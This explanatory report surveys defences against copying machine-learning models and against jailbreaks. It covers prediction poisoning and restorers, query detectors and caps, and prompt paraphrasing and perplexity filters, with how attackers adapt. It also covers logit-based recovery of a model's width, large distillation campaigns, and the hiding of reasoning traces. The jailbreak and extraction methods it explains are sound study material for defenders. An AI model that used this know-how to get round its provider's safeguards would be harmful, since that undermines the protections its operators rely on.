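An attacker can undo much of the effect of prediction poisoning with D-DAE, which uses a restorer to try to recover the original predictions. On Caltech256, poisoning made a naive attacker's copy almost 17 percentage points worse, and D-DAE recovered 14 of those points. On CUB200, it recovered only about half the loss. Against two other defenses, rounding and ModelGuard-W, D-DAE made the copy worse, probably because the restorer introduced errors of its own. An attacker can leave out the restorer when it does not help.

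The lookup attack, which produced most of the "best attack" figures, had an unrealistic advantage. Tang and colleagues could not test every possible list of scores, so they sampled lists close to the true scores, which a real attacker does not know. The figures for prediction poisoning and ModelGuard-W may therefore be too pessimistic. However, prediction poisoning also did badly on Caltech256 against D-DAE, which did not have this advantage.

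ModelGuard-S gave the best protection of the filters that return scores, and was about as effective as returning only the class. The attacker could still make a 75.2% accurate copy of an 85.7% accurate model. On CIFAR-10, the best attack produced a copy with 85.4% accuracy against ModelGuard-S and 87.9% with no defence. Tang and colleagues conclude that no defence works well with as few classes as CIFAR-10 has if it must preserve the predicted class.

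Honest users also receive the altered scores. All the filters in the table preserve the predicted class, but prediction poisoning and both versions of ModelGuard could change the scores by a total of 1.0. In a two-class model, that is enough to lower a 99% score to just above 50%.

Tang and colleagues measured one such drawback by testing how well the top score identified pictures unlike any in the training set. With ModelGuard-S, the AUC (0.5 is chance) stayed at 0.8 or more for changes of up to 0.75, and above 0.7 in most cases for changes of up to 1.5. The AUC is always 0.5 when the service returns only the class. Stronger settings of prediction poisoning can also change the predicted class. In *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), one such setting lowered the original model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.6% to 89.5%.

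### What this implies for an output auto-encoder

A trained output auto-encoder B applies the same function to every list of scores, and a restorer can learn to undo that kind of change. Suppose B moves two-class scores towards 0.5 by turning p into 0.5 + 0.6(p − 0.5), so that 0.98 becomes 0.788. An attacker who has worked out the rule can recover the original score by subtracting 0.5, dividing by 0.6 and adding 0.5.

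The attacker would probably not need B's parameters to do this. They could train other auto-encoders on shadow models' scores using the same recipe, which should give similar functions and enough pairs to train a restorer. Carlini and Wagner similarly used substitute auto-encoders to defeat MagNet, although their attack was on images.

B can keep the true scores secret only by giving the same output for different lists. Information theory makes this precise. If n numbers describe a list of scores, a bound that Tang and colleagues use for ModelGuard implies that any restorer R has

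average ‖R(B(y)) − y‖² ≥ (n/2πe) · exp(2h/n),

where h is the entropy of y given B(y), a measure of the uncertainty about the true scores that remains after the attacker has seen the filtered ones. If B never gives two lists the same output, no uncertainty remains, h is minus infinity and the bound is zero. ModelGuard-S merges lists deliberately, within a set limit on the change. An auto-encoder merges them only because its code is too narrow to keep them apart, and a loss that rewards accurate reconstruction works against even that.

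The filter makes no difference to some attacks, even if the attacker never undoes it. The attack on decision trees uses scores only to tell leaves apart, so it works as long as the filter keeps different scores different. An attacker can also train a copy directly on B(f(x)). That copy imitates the filtered service that customers pay for, so if the filtered scores are accurate enough for customers, they are probably accurate enough for the attacker too.

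Random noise in B's code, as in the later versions of Purifier, gives an attacker some extra work, but the attacker can repeat each query and average the answers unless B always returns the same answer to the same input. Replacing B from time to time may help the attacker, who then sees two different distortions of the same scores. Tang and colleagues found a leak of this kind in a variant of ModelGuard-S whose answers could change as its list of references grew. On Caltech256, 2,335 of 50,000 answers changed when the attacker repeated every query. Averaging the two answers cut the error in those scores from 0.300 to 0.193.

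These arguments rest on how other filters behave, since none of these extraction studies directly tests an auto-encoder placed after the model, and none of the seven defences Tang and colleagues tested is an auto-encoder. The closest comparisons are rounding and prediction poisoning, which also apply a fixed rule. Against the best attack, neither lowered the copy's accuracy by more than about five percentage points on Caltech256 or CUB200. An auto-encoder that merges more scores might do better, but until someone tests one against an attack like D-DAE, an operator has no good reason to rely on it to prevent copying.

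### Spotting the attacker's queries

*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests a defence against copying that checks the model's inputs. It uses a masked auto-encoder, which learns to rebuild pictures with some parts hidden, to judge whether an incoming picture looks like part of an attack. The auto-encoder is trained on the protected model's own training set, so it should rebuild unfamiliar pictures badly.

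Reconstruction error alone missed attackers who start with a few real training pictures and alter them slightly, because the auto-encoder rebuilds those as well as it rebuilds ordinary ones. Xie and colleagues therefore train a second classifier, h, to give the same answers from rebuilt pictures as the protected classifier f gives from the originals. If x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, the suspicion score is

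S(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖f(x) − h(x̂)‖²,

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The operator can refuse to answer a suspicious query, or make the user's computer solve a time-consuming puzzle first.

The table shows how many honest queries the system flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the attacker's queries.

| Attacker's queries | Honest queries flagged, MNIST | Honest queries flagged, CIFAR-10 |
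|---|---|---|
| Pictures from another public collection | 1.3% | 44.0% |
| Slightly altered training pictures | 27.4% | 56.7% |
| Synthetic pictures made without any real data | 0.0% | 12.5% |

On CIFAR-10, a service set to catch 95% of the KnockoffNets queries would also flag 44% of legitimate ones. The two rival detectors in the same tests did worse, flagging about 61% and 73%.

The excellent result on MNIST is a little suspicious, because the attacker's pictures were also handwritten digits, from a collection called EMNIST, and it is not obvious why the detector would flag them. The auto-encoder may have learned details of how MNIST's makers prepared their pictures. The honest queries in the test also came from MNIST, so the test would not show whether the detector also flags an honest customer who uses a different scanner.

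The CIFAR-10 test may also have been easier than a real attack, because the attacker's photographs came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. An attacker who collects new photographs of cats and trucks would send the same kind of pictures as an honest customer, and no detector that examines one picture at a time could reliably tell them apart. Tang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that attackers' queries look different from honest customers' queries. An attacker could also train a similar auto-encoder and discard any picture it rebuilds badly. Xie and colleagues tested three existing attacks, none designed to evade their detector.

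Attackers also make more accurate copies of a model with natural pictures than with altered ones. In Tang and colleagues' tests without a defence, the copy of the Caltech256 model was 83.0% accurate when the attacker used public photographs and 63.2% accurate when the attacker generated altered pictures from a small set of real ones.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

An operator can examine each user's whole query history instead of single queries. PRADA, an early system of this kind, looks for unusual patterns in each user's log. Such monitors fail when an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, as *FDINet* (2023) points out.

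A cap on queries has the same weakness, but it can slow down a single account considerably, depending on the model and on what the service returns. At one query a minute, copying the lender's ten-input model takes 11 minutes with exact scores and just under two hours with scores rounded to two decimals. Collecting the 50,000 answers for a KnockoffNets attack takes about 35 days with one account, or 17 hours with 50 accounts. Label-only parameter recovery, roughly estimated to need 120 billion queries, would take one account about 228,000 years.

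Charging for queries discourages only the attacks that need the most queries. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, 50,000 answers would cost $5 and 120 billion would cost $12 million. Caps and prices also apply to honest customers. A business that classifies 50,000 photographs a month sends as many queries as the attacker in Tang and colleagues' tests, so a cap low enough to stop the attacker would also stop the business.

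## Language-model services: rewriting prompts and restricting outputs

Language-model services usually filter input by having a second language model rewrite the prompt before it reaches the protected model, so Wavestone's comparison with a summarised prompt fits these filters almost literally. The rewrite is meant to preserve the meaning but not the attacker's exact wording, much as an auto-encoder should remove noise from an image of a digit. Most filters used with language models are not strictly auto-encoders, because they don't compress the user's text into a short code and rebuild it. To filter output, operators restrict the scores returned with an answer and hide the reasoning that led to it.

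### Why words differ from pixels

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes it comply anyway. In one kind of jailbreak, which closely resembles an adversarial example, a program searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that stops the model from refusing when the string follows a harmful request.

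This search is much harder than an attack on an image, because an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but has to replace a token with a different one. The attacker's program can use the gradient to choose promising swaps, but it must then try them one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate that an attack on text takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as one on an image. However, the attacker doesn't have to keep the change small, because nobody looks at the prompt.

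An image filter can in principle remove an attacker's noise without changing what the picture shows, but the harm in a harmful text request lies in its meaning, which a faithful rewrite preserves. The same is true of an instruction an attacker has planted in a web page for a model to read. A rewriting filter can remove a gibberish string from a harmful request, but the protected model must still recognise the request and refuse it.

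### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Jain and colleagues tested simple filters against an attack that appends 20 optimised tokens to a harmful request. They gave the attacker 513,000 model evaluations across two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. In the first test, ChatGPT paraphrased every prompt before it reached the protected model. Jain and colleagues describe paraphrasing as the natural counterpart of filters that encode and decode an image, and cite MagNet as an example of such filters.

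In the second test, they broke tokens into smaller pieces, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". They did this by skipping a random 40% of the steps that normally join fragments into longer tokens. The text stays the same, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens, which may disrupt an attack that depends on an exact combination.

The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

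| Model | No attack | Attack, no filter | Attack, paraphrased | Attack, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% | – |
| Falcon | 78% | 70% | – | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed almost the whole effect of the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which complied with nearly every harmful request even without an attack. The small drop to 88% for Alpaca came from ChatGPT sometimes refusing to paraphrase a request it recognised as harmful. In one example, the request was for a plan to break into a secure network. ChatGPT dropped the gibberish and reworded the request without changing its meaning, and the protected model then refused.

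Retokenisation was less effective. It also raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests from 6% to 11% when no attack was used. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse only normally tokenised requests.

Both filters also made answers to ordinary prompts worse. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow everyday instructions, paraphrasing lowered performance by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered an instruction instead, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Retokenisation lowered Vicuna's score from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

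The loss in quality could be larger for the work people now give to language models. Jain and colleagues limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, but a programmer may submit thousands of lines of code, where changing one name can break the program. They suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags, so that an honest user whose prompt is flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

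The detector they tested measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Perplexity, like the reconstruction error in MagNet, measures how unusual an input is. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For random tokens it can reach many thousands. The operator rejects prompts above a threshold. The filter caught virtually all the attacked prompts, but it also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, or 9% when it checked the text in short stretches. MagNet's detectors produced far fewer false alarms.

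### When the attacker knows about the rewriting

An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as a paraphraser with known parameters and found an input that made it output all ten tokens of a chosen adversarial string. An auto-encoder with known parameters has the same weakness. Jain and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret.

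The perplexity filter was more robust. An attack that also tried to keep perplexity low could usually pass the simple version of the filter, but was then barely more effective than no attack. The attack worked better with shorter strings. With ten tokens, it succeeded 52% of the time and passed the filter that checks short stretches of text 32% of the time, so at most 32% of these prompts did both.

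Jain and colleagues attributed much of this protection to the weakness of the search programs then available, and warned that it might not last. It probably hasn't, since agents like those in *Claudini* can now design stronger attacks on language models. The 2023 tests also covered only strings found by a program. A jailbreak in fluent prose, such as a made-up story that gives the model a reason to comply, has normal perplexity, and paraphrasing it can leave its argument intact.

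### Compressing a prompt

*Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024) introduced a filter that is closer to an auto-encoder's encoder. IBProtector extracts a short sub-prompt C from the user's prompt X and passes it to an unchanged language model. It follows the information-bottleneck principle, which in its general form minimises

I(X; C) − β · I(C; Y),

where Y is the answer the model should give. The first term favours a short extract that keeps little of the prompt. The second, weighted by β, favours keeping whatever determines the right answer. An auto-encoder must keep enough to rebuild its whole input, while this filter can discard anything that doesn't affect the answer.

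The protected model should refuse a harmful request, and the harmful words are what justify the refusal. The filter should therefore keep those words and drop the surrounding text that disguises the request. Its designers report that the extracts do highlight the most harmful parts. This is almost the reverse of cleaning a picture, because the filter makes the harmful content easier for the protected model to detect.

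The designers also report that IBProtector beat earlier defences without substantially affecting the model's answers or speed. They report that an extractor trained once can protect other models, and that training does not require the protected model's gradient. The extracts are hard for people to read, so an operator may learn little from them about why the model refused.

Paraphrasing and retokenisation have since become standard baselines. *LightDefense* (2025), which protects a model by shifting the probabilities of its output tokens, compares itself with both and still uses GPT-3.5 as the default paraphraser. The detailed evidence on rewriting therefore comes mostly from small models from 2023. Current models may handle paraphrased prompts better, but attackers can also use better models.

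### What a full list of scores reveals

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. A service that returns all these numbers reveals the model's internal width.

The last layer explains why. The model first summarises the text so far in a hidden vector h of d numbers, where d is the width. It then multiplies h by a fixed matrix W with one row per token:

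z = W · h.

If the vocabulary has V tokens, z has V entries but depends on only d numbers. If the attacker sends n different prompts and places the n lists of logits side by side in a table Z, then Z = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of a table is the largest number of its columns of which none is a combination of the others, and a product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors. The rank of Z is therefore at most d, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals d.

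Take a model with four tokens and a width of 2, whose matrix W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts give these results:

| Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

The attacker sees only the right-hand column. The third list is twice the second minus the first, and every further list will also be a combination of the first two, so the width must be 2.

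The attacker can also fill in missing scores. If a new list begins (4, 3, …), the only combination of the first two lists that fits is their sum, so the full list is (4, 3, 7, 5). In general, about d entries are enough to reconstruct all V.

The method works because a language model's vocabulary is much larger than its width, d, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) notes. Rounding errors in real scores make every list slightly independent of the others, so the attacker measures how much the lists vary in each direction and looks for a sharp drop after the first d directions. Rounding or added noise hides the width only if it is large enough to cover that drop.

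In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this method to estimate that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096. They estimated that learning such details about that model would cost under $1,000. They also showed that one full list of scores can identify the model that produced it, because different models restrict their outputs to different sets of combinations. Customers can use this to check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it.

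The table Z reveals something about W itself, but not its exact entries. For any invertible d-by-d matrix G,

W · H = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · H),

so W and W · G explain the visible scores equally well. An attacker can recover the last layer only up to this unknown G, and learns nothing directly about the many layers before it. This is a real leak of trade secrets, but it is far from a working copy of the model.

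### Limits on log-probabilities

A service can return only the logarithms of the few highest probabilities, called log-probabilities. These still carry the logits, because

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the last term is the same for every token. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels it and leaves the difference between their logits.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* treats an interface that returns every logit as a toy case, and goes on to reconstruct the logits from more limited answers, such as log-probabilities for the top few tokens. One way to do this uses a feature that lets customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, for example to favour certain words. If an attacker raises token i by a known amount b until it appears among the top few, and token r is also visible, then

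log pᵢ − log pᵣ = zᵢ + b − zᵣ.

The attacker knows b and can solve for zᵢ − zᵣ. If the service shows five tokens and one of them serves as the reference r, each query reveals four new scores. Scoring a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries per prompt. To measure a width of 4,096, the attacker needs scores for only slightly more than 4,096 tokens, on the same number of prompts. With 4,200 of each, the attack takes about 4.4 million short queries.

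A provider can block this route by calculating the log-probabilities before applying the customer's adjustments, so that raising a token does not reveal its score. It can also avoid offering the two features together. A third option is to return no probabilities, but customers then lose a way to measure the model's confidence in each word.

### Training a model on the answers

An attacker can copy what a language model can do even if the service returns only text. The attacker sends many prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. Attackers can copy classifiers in a similar way. Researchers call this method distillation, the original model the teacher and the second model the student.

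For a prompt x, let f(y | x) be the probability that the teacher gives the answer y, and let g(y | x) be the student's probability for the same answer. Training lowers the average of −log g(y | x) over the answers the attacker has collected. With enough answers, this average approaches

−Σ_y f(y | x) log g(y | x) = H(f) + D(f ‖ g),

where H(f) is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which the student cannot change, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The total is lowest when g equals f. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's probabilities without ever seeing them, because the teacher draws its answers from those probabilities. Hiding the scores only means that the attacker needs more answers.

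Each answer also carries far more information than a digit classifier's label, which holds at most 3.3 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer can hold up to about 8,300. Ordinary text is predictable and carries much less, but a filter that cut it to a few bits would leave customers with no answer.

According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the student's ability depends partly on how many answers the attacker can obtain and how much computing power is available for training. Distillation is also a routine, legitimate technique. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI offers customers tools for it. A provider therefore cannot treat every customer who collects answers for training as an attacker.

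### Copying on a large scale

Companies began to publish figures on unauthorised distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

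Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Anthropic describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one, and one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Single prompts also look harmless, but thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same skill, reveal a campaign.

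ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a September news report, describes a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the total for the three campaigns in February. The summary also says that some laboratories bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers or secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude.

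Transcripts are particularly difficult for any filter because honest users wrote the prompts for their own purposes. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that attacks that use transcripts remain hard to block.

The companies that publish these accusations compete with the laboratories they accuse, and outsiders can check little of the evidence. Anthropic says it matched account data to specific laboratories and, in some cases, to named staff. OpenAI gave no technical evidence when it linked part of a campaign in July 2026 to Moonshot AI, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes.

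### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning trace is especially useful for training a student model because it shows how to reach the answer. If the answer to a mathematics problem is three tokens long and the trace is 3,000 tokens long, the trace provides a thousand times as many tokens to learn from.

Providers therefore often hide the trace or show only a summary. Google quickly stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, according to the newsletter Interconnects. A summary acts as a downstream filter, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the reasoning than the full trace does.

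Anthropic measured how much this helps, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 from October 2026. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. Summarising the traces lowered the score by 8.6 points but still left a capable student. Without the student's score before this training, the two figures do not show what share of the benefit the summaries removed.

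OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security tasks. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that student models trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, even after a light round of reinforcement learning.

An attacker can try to replace the missing trace. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's campaign used prompts that told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The result can be useful for training even if it doesn't match the original reasoning. An attacker could also summarise the traces of a model that shows them, then train a network to expand the summaries back into traces. D-DAE restores a classifier's altered scores in a similar way.

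Other designers keep the trace visible but make it less useful for training another model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced an algorithm for this, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting the trace before release. According to the second paper, the best earlier methods harmed the teacher model's performance so much that they were impractical. Prediction poisoning caused a similar problem for classifiers, because customers also receive the altered output.

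### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

Hiding the trace works only if the model does not reveal it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators of the July campaign got the company's models to reproduce protected reasoning in a visible form, without breaking its encryption. OpenAI then fixed the fault that had let them carry protected material from one conversation into another. It had seen 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four each, so no practical cap per account would have stopped them. The number of users had risen to 15,000 by the time OpenAI stopped the operation on 28 July.

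OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes defences that support one another. One, O'Shei reports, is a true output filter, a classifier that scans the text the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. Another drops the protected reasoning whenever someone edits an earlier message in the conversation. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If the tests used a fixed set of attacks, this large improvement is weaker evidence of protection against attackers who study the new defences and adapt.

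Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence from real use that its new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. According to 许, new accounts on Anthropic's API can no longer edit Claude's earlier messages, and a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests.

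The reduction is in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It does not measure how many ordinary answers attackers still collect, and such answers, together with summaries, were enough to train the student that scored 71.8%. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

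The restrictions burden honest customers too. The classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but customers also pay for the requests it wrongly blocks. Some developers have had to rewrite their software to fit the new rules. O'Shei objects that users pay for the hidden reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. If customers cannot see it, a faulty agent may run longer before anyone notices.

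Providers also lose revenue when they block distillers, who are paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and called the lost revenue meaningful. It urged other developers to adopt similar defences, since attackers can otherwise move to a less protected model.
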